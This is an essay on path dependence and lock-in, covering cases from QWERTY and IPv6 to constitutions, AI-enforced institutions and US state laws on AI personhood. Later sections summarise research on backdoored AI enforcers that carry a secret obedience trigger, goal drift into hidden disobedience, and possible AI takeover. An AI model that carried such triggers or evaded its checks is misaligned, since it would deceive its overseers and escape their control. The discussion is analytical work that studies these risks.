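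In the table, A wins because it starts out better. In Arthur's fuller model, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out step by step, the winner depends on chance. Suppose half of all people get 10 from A and 8 from B when nobody else uses either, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to what the next person gets from it. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, everyone who arrives chooses A, including people who prefer B. If the two kinds of people arrive in random order, each technology starts with an even chance of winning, and one gets that far ahead after about 440 arrivals on average. If A gets ten users ahead, its chance of winning rises to about 74 percent.

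Chance matters much less when returns diminish, because random events in the early years average out. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so some buyers turn to other kinds of power and the market ends up divided.

### Where increasing returns come from

High set-up costs are one reason institutions and standards become hard to change. If a factory costs $10 million to build, that adds $10,000 to the cost of each product if it makes a thousand, but only $10 if it makes a million. Learning is another reason. Arthur points out that supersonic aircraft improved quickly once engineers had experience of real ones in the air. He also thought that steam cars might have become better than petrol cars if companies had kept developing them. Claims like this are hard to test because nobody knows how good an abandoned technology would have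 become.

Network effects arise when users benefit from being compatible with each other. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge if the lines it connects to use the same one. Expectations can add to this effect. If buyers believe that one standard will win, they choose it early to avoid being left with the loser, and so it wins, even if they had little reason to believe it would.

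A public register of AI agents could have increasing returns from all these sources. The government would pay for the software once, and clerks would get better at using it. Banks and courts would connect to the register because agents were listed there, and companies would enrol their agents because they expected banks to require it. A second register might then attract few agents, even if it had better privacy rules.

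### QWERTY

The economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the most famous example of lock-in. In the early 1870s Christopher Sholes was developing a typewriter whose type bars jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. He rearranged the letters so that the bars came from different directions on most words, which produced the QWERTY layout. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout, and schools taught it because employers wanted it.

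In the 1930s August Dvorak offered an alternative to the QWERTY keyboard layout, which its supporters said was much faster. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) repeated a US Navy claim that the gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of work. Hardly anyone switched. Few typists learned Dvorak because few offices had the machines, and few offices bought the machines because few typists knew the layout. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system and that "decentralized decision making" had kept it there.

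The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reviewed the evidence and found that most claims for the Dvorak keyboard's superiority came from Dvorak himself, who had supervised the Navy study as a lieutenant commander. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they call the study "transparently rigged" and say that several other studies found little or no advantage. If the keyboard had been much better, a company with hundreds of typists could have retrained them all and kept the profit without waiting for anyone else to switch.

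Laboratory evidence also favoured the sceptics of lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who never found participants staying with an inferior product. They concluded that theorists worry about a danger that hardly ever occurs in real markets. But people in a laboratory have not spent two years learning a keyboard or filled an office with machines, so the experiment is a better test of whether people can coordinate a switch than of whether they would give up skills and equipment they already have.

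Later research on the layout's origins partly supports both sides. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability calculations and computer searches of letter patterns, and found strong support for David's and Arthur's arguments. But Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, found that QWERTY and its relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their own settings. So the layout may owe its form to nineteenth-century machinery and still not have been a mistake.

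### Would a better option win anyway?

Liebowitz and Margolis also criticize Arthur's table. If people can see all of it and expect a hundred others to follow, they will choose B from the start. If they can't see that far, someone who owns B can still profit by getting them to choose it. She could pay the first twenty people the 63 they need and recover the money from later users, who get far more from B than they would from A. The owner of A could offer discounts too, but A creates less total value to fund them. Lock-in to a known mistake therefore requires that somebody know B is better but fail to profit from that knowledge.

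Their favourite case is the contest between two video cassette formats, Sony's Betamax and VHS. Beta went on sale about two years before VHS reached American shops, so under Arthur's model it should have won. But Beta's first cassettes held one hour, too short for a film. In 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine that recorded for four hours, and VHS was outselling Beta within months. Magazine tests at the time found no clear difference in picture quality, though many people remember Beta as the better format. Broadcasters, who cared more about editing than about playing time, later adopted a version of Beta.

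In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis think the argument became confused because economists used the term "path dependence" for claims of very different strength. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence and illustrate them with invented versions of the video story.

| Degree | What happens | Invented video example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts and does no harm | The formats are equally good and VHS wins by luck |
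| Second | An early choice lasts and proves worse, but nobody could have known | Beta later improves in a way no early buyer could foresee |
| Third | An early choice lasts although people knew, or could have known, of a better one they could feasibly have reached | Most buyers prefer Beta, but each wrongly thinks the others want VHS |

Liebowitz and Margolis's "Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History" (1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, early choices persist but cause no inefficiency. In the second, a choice that was reasonable given what people knew turns out to be inferior and is expensive to reverse. In the third, people end up with an inferior outcome that they could have avoided with what they knew at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common, but deny that anyone has shown a clear case of the third in a private market.

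This denial is less sweeping than it looks, because their definition counts the cost of organising a change as an ordinary cost. If it would cost $50 million to persuade everyone to adopt a format that is worth $40 million more, they would say that the market made no mistake. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a government should step in. But in both the second and third degrees, people can still become stuck with an arrangement they would not choose again.

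Both sides of the dispute agree that early choices can last long after their original reasons have gone. Most English speakers still type on QWERTY, even on phones, which have no type bars to jam. The sceptics' evidence shows that when losses are large and visible, somebody is tempted to organise a switch, at least in a market where people can own the better option, sell it and discount it. This evidence is of little use where nobody can do those things, as Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge. They note that for much of history citizens could not choose their government, and that people under a despot cannot sign an enforceable contract to pay him to leave. In such cases, they write, poor arrangements "might have considerable permanence".

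Liebowitz and Margolis are less certain about law. They cite work by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on American states' laws for limited liability companies, which found that the first version of a provision did not reliably become the standard one. But states can copy each other's company laws and may lose business if theirs are bad. Liebowitz and Margolis are "less sanguine" that bad rules will disappear where judges build new law on old decisions.

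### Why politics corrects itself more slowly

The economic historian Douglass North applied Arthur's argument to institutions in his 1990 book *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*. A new constitution or court system costs a lot to set up, officials and citizens learn to work with it, and other organisations adapt to it. People also invest in whatever skills the rules reward. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) retells North's example that if rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Successful pirates then have money and a reason to oppose coastguards.

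North's argument doesn't depend on the keyboard story and others like it, which Liebowitz and Margolis complain he accepted without checking. He thought markets would correct many mistakes if information were easy to get and competition strong, but that politics seldom meets either condition.

David (1994) argues in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that institutions are hard to change partly because the members of an organisation need shared codes and channels of information to work together. He compares these to long-lasting machinery. A tax office, for example, has forms, job titles, filing habits and a common idea of what counts as income. If a new law abolished the office, its successor would have to rebuild all of that or hire the same people.

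Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that increasing returns are likely to be common in politics, where some decisions become "almost impossible to reverse". He attributes this to four features of political life.

One reason institutions are hard to change is that reform requires collective action. Suppose a rule costs 10 million citizens $20 each and gives 1,000 companies $100,000 each. Repeal would benefit the country, because the citizens lose $200 million in total and the companies gain $100 million. But a citizen has little reason to spend a weekend campaigning to save $20, while each company has good reason to pay for a lobbyist. Someone who invents a better phone can sell it to one customer at a time, but someone with an idea for a better law has to persuade enough people to pass it for everyone.

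Power is another reason institutions become hard to change. A governing party can redraw electoral districts, appoint judges or change who may vote, whereas a company that sells a poor product can't normally forbid its rivals to sell a better one. The councils on the reservations that Dippel studied gave election winners similar power. A small early advantage can grow in the same way as technology A's early lead, except that here the leader can change the payoffs.

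Political institutions are also dense, meaning that each law depends on many others. Pensions, which Pierson drew on in his earlier work on the welfare state, are a good example. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and pays $5,000 of it towards the pensions of people who have already retired. If her government switched to private savings, she would have to save $5,000 a year for her own old age while still paying $5,000 for today's pensioners, who can't go back and save. A country might therefore keep its state pensions even if it would choose private savings when starting again, because no generation is willing to pay twice.

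Finally, politics is complex and opaque, so feedback is slow. A shopkeeper discovers within days that a new till makes queues longer, but a change in how teachers are trained may take fifteen years to affect school leavers. By then, several ministers will have held the post and the schools will have changed in other ways too. Voters may never find out whether the reform worked, while people who profit from it directly know what they stand to lose if it is reversed.

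These obstacles slow change but don't rule it out. Governments, unlike markets, can order everybody to switch at once. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 percent of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided otherwise in 1963, partly because Sweden's neighbours drove on the right, and the whole country changed sides on the morning of 3 September 1967. Drivers choosing a side of the road was Arthur's first example of lock-in, but Sweden could switch because no group lost its income and nobody could benefit from keeping the old rule alone.

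### Three tests of durability

Written constitutions usually require large majorities to amend, but few last long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that about half of the national constitutions adopted since 1789 end within about 18 years and that about 19 percent reach the age of fifty. Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution expire after 19 years, which is close to the median lifespan the book estimates.

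These figures also give little support to the idea that constitutions become more secure with age. If the risk of replacement were the same every year and half were replaced by age 18, about 15 percent would reach age 50, only slightly below the estimated 19 percent. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer when many groups take part in drafting them, when they are more detailed, and when they are reasonably easy to amend. Easier amendment gives opponents less reason to replace the whole constitution.

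A labour system in the Andes suggests that a rule can have effects long after it is abolished. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish colonial rulers made native communities in parts of Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell compared districts on either side of part of the old boundary, where the land and people had been similar before the system began. She estimated that households inside the boundary consume about 25 percent less today, and that children there are about six percentage points more likely to be stunted.

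No official has enforced the system for two centuries, so its effects must have lasted by other means. Dell points to land ownership and roads. The colonial state limited large estates inside the zone because they competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, large landowners had secure property and the influence to get roads built. The estates were harsh places to work, but the roads remained and let nearby farmers take crops to market. Inside the zone, more people still farm mainly to feed themselves.

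The internet's addressing system has been hard to change even though almost nobody defends the old version. Every device that communicates directly over the internet needs a numerical address. IPv4, the version in general use since the 1980s, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers saw that these would run out and in 1995 published the first specification of a replacement, IPv6, which has more addresses than anyone could use. The central stock of unassigned IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. In 2012 fewer than 1 percent of Google's users reached it over IPv6. By late 2025 the figure was still just under half, though it was far higher in France and India than in Spain.

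IPv6 has spread slowly because it is not directly compatible with IPv4. A company that adopted only IPv6 could not reach customers who had only IPv4, so it must run both, and it saves nothing until nearly everyone else has moved. Engineers also found a way for all the devices in a household or office to share one address, with equipment at the boundary tracking which message belongs to which device. This solves each company's address shortage cheaply and removes its reason to help end the shortage for everyone. Prices now encourage the move to IPv6. Since February 2024, Amazon's cloud business has charged half a cent an hour, or about $44 a year, for each public IPv4 address.

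IPv6 is hard for Liebowitz and Margolis to explain, since the better option was public and well known. But nobody owned it, so nobody could give it away to the first users and charge later ones. They could still reply that for most companies the patch was cheaper than switching, so waiting was no mistake. That may not fully explain why a change that most engineers wanted has taken thirty years.

### Are the long-run effects real?

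Dell's study belongs to a large literature that traces modern differences to distant events. The economist Morgan Kelly challenged much of this literature in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). His objection is based on the fact that nearby districts share soil, weather, languages and trade, so they tend to have similar incomes today and similar histories.

Suppose a researcher has data on 100 districts in ten clusters of ten, and the districts within each cluster are almost identical. She has only about ten independent pieces of evidence. If she treats them as a hundred, her margin of error will be about three times too small, and she may mistake a coincidence for a real pattern.

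Kelly checked 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the real historical event with randomly generated maps on which nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, the random maps often fitted the modern data better than the real history did. When he replaced the modern outcomes with random patterns, the historical event often seemed to explain those as well.

Defenders of this research reply that its evidence goes beyond a match between two maps. Comparing close neighbours across a boundary removes many of the broad regional patterns that make random maps fit. Researchers can also look for the intermediate steps between cause and outcome, as Dell did with records of landownership and schooling, and random noise would not usually predict those too. These are good answers for studies that do this work carefully. They help less with studies that compare whole countries or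 regions, and even a boundary can separate two clusters that differ for some other reason.

Kelly's criticism is about how confident researchers can be, and it doesn't show that history has no lasting effects. It also doesn't affect the constitutional figures or the internet measurements, since neither depends on comparing neighbouring places. Dell's exact figure of 25 percent deserves more caution than the account of land and roads behind it. Even without such studies, there is evidence of lasting effects in the American West, where people still use water rights that miners and farmers first claimed in the nineteenth century.

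### What makes an arrangement last?

France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791, but its Civil Code dates from 1804, and the prefects who represent the central government in each region date from 1800. Legislators have amended the Code heavily and changed the prefects' powers, but no revolution or foreign occupation got rid of either for good. New rulers needed property titles and marriages to remain valid and tax collection to continue from their first day. They could replace the constitution without disrupting these, but replacing the Civil Code would have put existing contracts in doubt.

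The wording of a rule, and even the majority required to change it, can be a poor guide to how long an arrangement will last. How many people and systems have adapted to it, and whether they must all change together, matters more. In 1886, railways in the American South moved one rail inward by three inches on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. They could do this because a group of companies owned the lines and all gained from joining the northern network. The move to IPv6 involved millions of owners and had no common date. Pensions are harder still to change because some people would lose money they had counted on and can vote to keep it.

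The same differences would apply to a law that let AI systems own property. Suppose a legislature passes one, and a year later 200 AI systems own $40 million of property between them. If legislators change their minds, officials could buy out every owner and close the register within a few months. Ten years later, AI systems might own a fifth of the country's commercial buildings, with mortgages from ordinary banks, and pension funds might hold shares in companies that AI systems run. Repeal would take the same vote, but banks would need to know who owed them the mortgages, pensioners would see their savings fall, and the AI systems would have money to spend on keeping the law.

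## Could advanced AI make a governance arrangement permanent?

A later legislature could still repeal a law that let AI systems own property, however hard that became. The law's defenders would eventually change their minds, lose influence or die. Some researchers think advanced AI could make repeal impossible, because rulers could put the rules under the control of AI systems that don't die or change their minds.

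### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) uses a broad definition of lock-in: an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely, when there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how things would turn out. For example, suppose six very different arrangements are plausible today as the legal status of AI systems in the year 5000. If a treaty signed in 2050 leaves only one of them with a real chance, the treaty has locked in the legal status of AI systems.

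Under this definition, lock-in depends on how uncertain a very well-informed forecaster would still be, so the world can keep changing after lock-in. For example, two parties might alternate in power forever, one letting AI systems own land and the other taking the land away. If that cycle became almost certain to continue, it would be locked in, even though the law kept changing. Lock-in can also preserve variety. If many groups left for space in different directions and nobody could ever coordinate them again, a single world government would become very unlikely.

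The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in as the point when key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this wording because it requires deciding whose ability to make changes counts. For example, an AI police force might be able to overthrow a constitution but never do so, because its makers trained it not to want to. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decree from the considered view of a society that is open to changing its mind but unlikely to.

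### How an AI-enforced constitution would work

The mechanism requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and his co-authors define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The philosopher William MacAskill condenses their argument into four steps in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He starts from a world with one dominant power, which could be a country, company, alliance or world government.

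1. The rulers train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it.
2. They give it the power to do so. It could run the country, or they could build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. They store copies of its weights in many places.
4. They restart the original from time to time and have it check whether the AI systems now in service still have their original goals.

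The first step would preserve more than a written text, because the AGI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders and would remember their answers. A later government could ask the system about a technology the founders had never imagined, whereas readers of the Bible cannot ask its writers about cloning.

Storing several copies protects the system from accidental damage. Suppose an entry in one copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between repairs. If the system keeps three copies and accepts the version that most of them share, it will get the entry wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With seven copies, it will get the entry wrong about once in 3 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the rulers would need to keep them far apart.

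The last step deals with drift, meaning gradual changes in an AI system's goals as it learns. Suppose the constitution reserves judgeships for humans, and in 2300 a judge replaces failing parts of her brain with chips until nothing of the original is left. The government could restart twenty copies of the original AGI, which would not have had time to drift, give them the arguments in different orders, and let them discuss whether she is still human. If the copies disagreed regardless of the order, Finnveden and colleagues suggest the government could choose a safe but imperfect answer and keep such questions away from its AI systems in future.

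### Why the usual causes of change would weaken

| Cause of change | How it has worked | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | A new leader has different views from the old one | AI enforcers don't age, and exact copies replace any that fail |
| Reinterpretation | Judges give old words new meanings | The restarted original has the final word |
| Revolt | Soldiers join the crowd or refuse to fire | AI soldiers share the constitution's goals |
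| Conquest | Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | The ruling power has no serious rival |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | The ruling power restricts inventions, or there is little left to invent |

The evidence is mixed on how much political change depends on rulers dying. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, and an immortal ruler would gain little without loyal enforcers.

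Preventing revolt would be harder if rulers had to watch everyone. Finnveden and his co-authors consider an extreme case in which a separate AGI constantly watches each person. In 2022, renting chips that could probably match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching 8 billion people at that price would cost $700 trillion a year, more than six times what the world produces. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion, about 6 percent of today's output. Finnveden and his co-authors think much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for space without permission.

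Independent AI systems would be harder to monitor than humans. A loyal AGI might not understand what a more capable system was doing, so the ruling power might have to ban any AI more capable than its own. The misaligned systems that Salib and Goldstein want to give economic rights would therefore cause such a state more trouble than its other citizens.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Two countries could use the same method without a world government. They would write a treaty, train AI systems to uphold it, and agree that every military and police AI system on both sides would obey it. MacAskill thinks such treaties, which would not have to last forever, could appeal to both sides because they would avoid the damage of war and economic conflict.

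A self-enforcing treaty would prevent a stronger party from breaking its promises to a weaker one. The United States guaranteed the Cherokee their land, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it grew stronger. Under a self-enforcing treaty, the stronger side's own soldiers would refuse orders to violate the agreement. Humans and AI systems with separate institutions could use such a treaty to protect the boundary between them.

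The treaty would be hard to verify, because each side would have to confirm that the other's AI systems had the treaty as their goal and that the other side had no hidden army without that goal. MacAskill expects future advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, to make this possible in principle. A treaty between humans and much more capable AI systems would be even harder to verify, because humans might have to rely on the other side's explanation of how its systems worked.

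### Can anyone build a reliable enforcer?

Nobody can yet give an AI system a chosen goal and be sure it has that goal. Finnveden and his co-authors accept this, but argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of the task. The AI systems enforcing the arrangement could be about as capable as humans. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant power could ban competing systems. And their aims would only need to be close enough to the founders'.

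Deliberate sabotage may be harder to rule out than honest error. Suppose a programmer multiplies two huge prime numbers and trains the enforcer to obey anyone who can name them. The enforcer could check the answer at once, but a tester without the secret could not practically find it. The system could pass every test and still start obeying the programmer whenever the programmer chose. Finnveden and colleagues discuss this kind of trigger and suggest having other AI systems supervise the enforcer whenever it receives an unprecedented input, or examining its network's internal workings.

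It is also unclear how much an enforcer would drift. A Redwood Research blog post co-written by Westover and Khandelwal gives two opposing arguments. The first is that a system aligned with its specification is in a very particular state, so most changes would move it away from that state. The second is that developers would notice and correct open disobedience, so a system could drift only into hidden disobedience, which is also a very particular state. The latter argument makes random drift less worrying as long as someone is checking the system, but it is less reassuring if the enforcer has taken over the checking.

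Finnveden and his co-authors are confident that a society could store its goals and defend itself against outside threats, but less sure about alignment and drift. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. Their claim is about what people could build with enough effort, and they only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to. If alignment fails, they think misaligned AI systems would probably rule instead of ordinary politics continuing, and that this could also be permanent.

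### The price of never being surprised

A constitution can't cover every future case, and new inventions would create more hard ones. The surest way to avoid them is to stop the world from changing. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that a sufficiently cautious government could halt philosophy, technology and even social change in general. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because that would be possible even if society stagnated completely.

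If two blocs shared the world and one stopped improving its technology, the other could overtake it within years. A constitution that forbade such improvements could therefore last only under a world government or if weapons strongly favoured defenders. A looser constitution could survive more competition, but its AI interpreters would have to decide more questions that the founders had never considered.

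According to *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, human constitutions deter the abuse of power, partly by dividing it. The essay cites Polybius, who credited Rome's stability to consuls, senate and assemblies that could each check the others. MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution would instead put interpretation and enforcement under one goal, so a mistake in that goal would affect both. Rulers could divide the work among several AGIs with different training, but those systems might then disagree about what the constitution meant.

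### Other routes and "lock-in escape velocity"

MacAskill describes several other developments that could have lasting effects. People might live indefinitely, or an ageless AI system might imitate a dead ruler. He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Parents and companies could choose the values of the beings they created, and a dictator might never need to spy on citizens designed to admire him. People might also edit their own minds, for instance, to make their faith unshakeable.

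Other developments would remove sources of disruption. One group could gain control of the whole world, or inventors could run out of important things to discover. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that borders stopped moving. MacAskill thinks this could happen between star systems, in which case the first settlers of a system might keep it indefinitely. Whoever wrote the rules for claiming stars would then influence politics long afterwards.

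A group doesn't need any of this technology when it first takes power. A government might secure itself for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He suggests that even the American founders might have achieved it, if the United States developed superintelligence first and AI systems then enforced institutions based on the founders' ideas.

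A government has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk of losing power keeps falling. Suppose the risk is 10 percent in every period of about 1,000 years. After ten periods, the government has a 35 percent chance of still being in power, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. But if the risk halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. AI-enforced institutions matter here mainly because they could keep the risk falling.

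### How much could this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. This could mean there is a one in three chance that the future's value will be completely settled this century and a two in three chance that it won't be settled at all. It could also mean that the future's value is certain to be partly settled this century. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

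The figure is his personal judgement, and his evidence supports the assumptions behind it but not the number itself. He cites forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, that put the chance of AGI at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. He expects such an explosion to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest, and he expects its leaders to want protection from new weapons and ideas. He also gives many examples of rulers who tried to eliminate rival beliefs, such as Pope Innocent III, who launched a crusade against the Cathars.

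A rough calculation, which is not MacAskill's, shows how sensitive the figure is to its assumptions. It starts with the 90 percent chance of AGI and adds three conditions: people learn to build reliable enforcers, a dominant power or stable balance emerges, and the leaders choose to fix the rules. If each condition is 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that AGI arrives and all three hold is 31 percent, close to MacAskill's third. If each is 50 percent likely, the chance is 11 percent. His other routes would raise both figures. The fall in variance also depends on how much the possible futures differ in value, since settling on one of several equally good constitutions would hardly reduce the variance.

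### Would it all wash out?

Sceptics reply that the effects of people's actions fade over long periods. Empires have fallen, religions have split, and most national constitutions have lasted only decades. On this view, AI-enforced rules would also disappear eventually, and only extinction has lasting effects.

MacAskill compares history to a game of roulette, in which the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. Past societies kept changing because rulers died, heirs disagreed and inventions upset the balance of power. He expects technology to remove many of these causes, so past instability is weak evidence that future societies will keep changing. Finnveden et al. add that if society has a fixed, nonzero chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will eventually enter one. Even at 0.1 percent a year, the chance is 63 percent within a thousand years. This argument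 assumes that such a state is possible, which a sceptic would doubt.

MacAskill also denies that extinction is a special case. He thinks that if humans died out, another species would probably evolve and build a civilisation, and if none did, there would be about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly change who lives here. Similarly, AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own. Someone who worries about an AI takeover because of its long-run effects already believes that it matters who is in charge. This is a good reply to a sceptic with that worry, but not to one who thinks nobody can predict any effects so far ahead.

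In the 2021 Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this century could be the most important ever, and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, repeats the case for AI-enforced institutions and holds that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Like the earlier work, it offers arguments about what should be possible, because nobody has an AGI to experiment with.

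Newer criticism has come mostly from readers. One, responding to MacAskill's summary, asked whether several AI institutions with conflicting values would face natural selection. Another argued that those who fix their values will lose to those who keep the ability to change. Finnveden and his co-authors' partial answer is that AI systems with different goals might be equally good at gathering resources and winning wars, so competition would not favour any particular goal. That seems right for a broad goal, such as preserving democracy, but wrong for a constitution that limits how its enforcers may fight or improve themselves. In that case, selection would favour permissive constitutions until one side won or the balance of power became stable.

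Another objection is that even if the effects could last, no one can tell whether they would be good. Immortal rulers might entrench their prejudices, for example, or they might learn from centuries of mistakes. This weakens the case that people can deliberately improve the far future, but it gives no reason to think that a bad constitution would be easier to escape.

### Who would count as a party?

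*Beyond Existential Risk* includes the legal rights of digital beings among the things that could become locked in. A constitution for a world with AI systems would have to define who may own property, sue, vote and amend the rules. It could therefore lock in either shared or separate institutions, and could give either humans or AI systems the weaker position.

| | Humans are weaker | AI systems are weaker |
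|---|---|---|
| **Shared institutions** | Everyone has the same vote, and AI systems outnumber humans and set the land tax | AI systems can own things and sue in ordinary courts, but can never vote |
| **Separate institutions** | Humans govern a few zones, while AI systems control the energy and land outside them | AI systems trade in their own currency, and only humans decide when they may exchange it |

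Finnveden et al. note that an institution could be stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as voting. Its laws could still change, but the definition of a voter would become its most important rule. Suppose the permanent text lets a majority of "persons" change any law. If copies of an AI system count as persons, whoever can afford the most computers controls the law. If only humans count, AI systems can never gain the vote, even if everyone alive later believes they deserve it.

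Reinterpretation has often corrected this kind of exclusion. In 1873 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment did not stop Illinois from refusing to let Myra Bradwell practise law because she was a woman. In 1971 the court used the same amendment, with its wording unchanged, to strike down a law that preferred men over women as administrators of estates. If the judges in 1971 had been able to ask the amendment's drafters what it meant, and had been bound by the answer, they might have upheld the law.

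The founders of an AI-enforced constitution would have little experience to draw on. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. Today's documents for AI systems are at least easy to replace, and Claude's constitution has already been revised (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). According to McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, the American government has tried to dictate the values of AI models. Whoever won a contest over those values just before AI systems became the enforcers would have far more influence than any earlier winner.

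The method also limits the rights the constitution can grant AI systems. The AI systems that enforce it would have to let others read their thoughts, test them in staged crises and reset them whenever they seemed to drift. If every AI system owned its weights and had an inalienable right to them, as *Against Coercion* proposes, nobody could do this to an enforcer without its consent. So the drafters would have to exempt the enforcers from equal rights or build enforcers that agreed to the treatment. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that this treatment could be a serious wrong if the systems matter morally, though they think it may be possible to design systems that it would not harm.

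## Which rules and systems for AI agents are being settled now?

In late 2026, American legislators are deciding whether an AI system can ever be a legal person, and judges are deciding who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Software companies are deciding how agents connect to services, identify themselves and make payments. The companies' choices can take hold without a vote if enough users adopt them. These decisions are all smaller than writing a permanent constitution for humans and AI systems, which nobody has tried to do.

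### State laws against AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal status, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws. The article counts all four as bans on AI personhood, but their wording differs in ways that could matter later.

Idaho's 2022 law rules out personhood for artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and the environment. Utah's law, in force since May 2024, bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI or in ten other categories, such as weather, plants and bodies of water (Utah Code, *Legal personhood restricted*, 2024). The definitions in the Utah Code (2024) cover the rights and obligations of companies as well as those of humans, so the ban also stops the state from giving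 AI agents a limited status like a company's.

North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it (Liebman, 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*), but kept a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes. Tennessee's April 2026 law also uses a definition, under which "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, software or any type of machine (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*). Judges use such definitions to read existing statutes, and a definition would not obviously stop a later legislature from, for example, letting registered AI agents hold an insurance deposit. Utah's legislators would have to repeal or override their ban before doing so.

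They could do that with an ordinary majority, because one legislature cannot normally bind the next. But nothing in the law would prompt them to, since none of these laws and bills has an expiry date or requires a scientific review (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all copy Utah's definitions and its list of 11 excluded categories. The Washington bill came about because voters in the city of Everett had given a river legal rights, and AI was one of the other categories on the list.

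The laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, they mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in a court case. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, is challenging Utah's law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026. If the group wins, a case about animals could reopen the question of personhood for AI systems.

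Newer bills go further. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning property, including bank accounts and digital assets, and from serving as a company's director or manager. Owners and users would be responsible for harm the systems cause, and developers could be liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" would not remove anyone's liability. In Ohio, the bill would rule out economic rights of the kind Salib and Goldstein propose.

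The bill would also leave a gap in the case of the agent that paid $5,000 for computing time it never received. Anything an AI system earns or holds would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". A different company could be responsible for each, and the bill does not rank them.

Ohio's bill has not passed. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, who chairs the House technology committee, said in November that none of the AI bills there was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Oklahoma's House approved a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March. The last action listed in PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar in April. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for an end to states regulating AI on their own.

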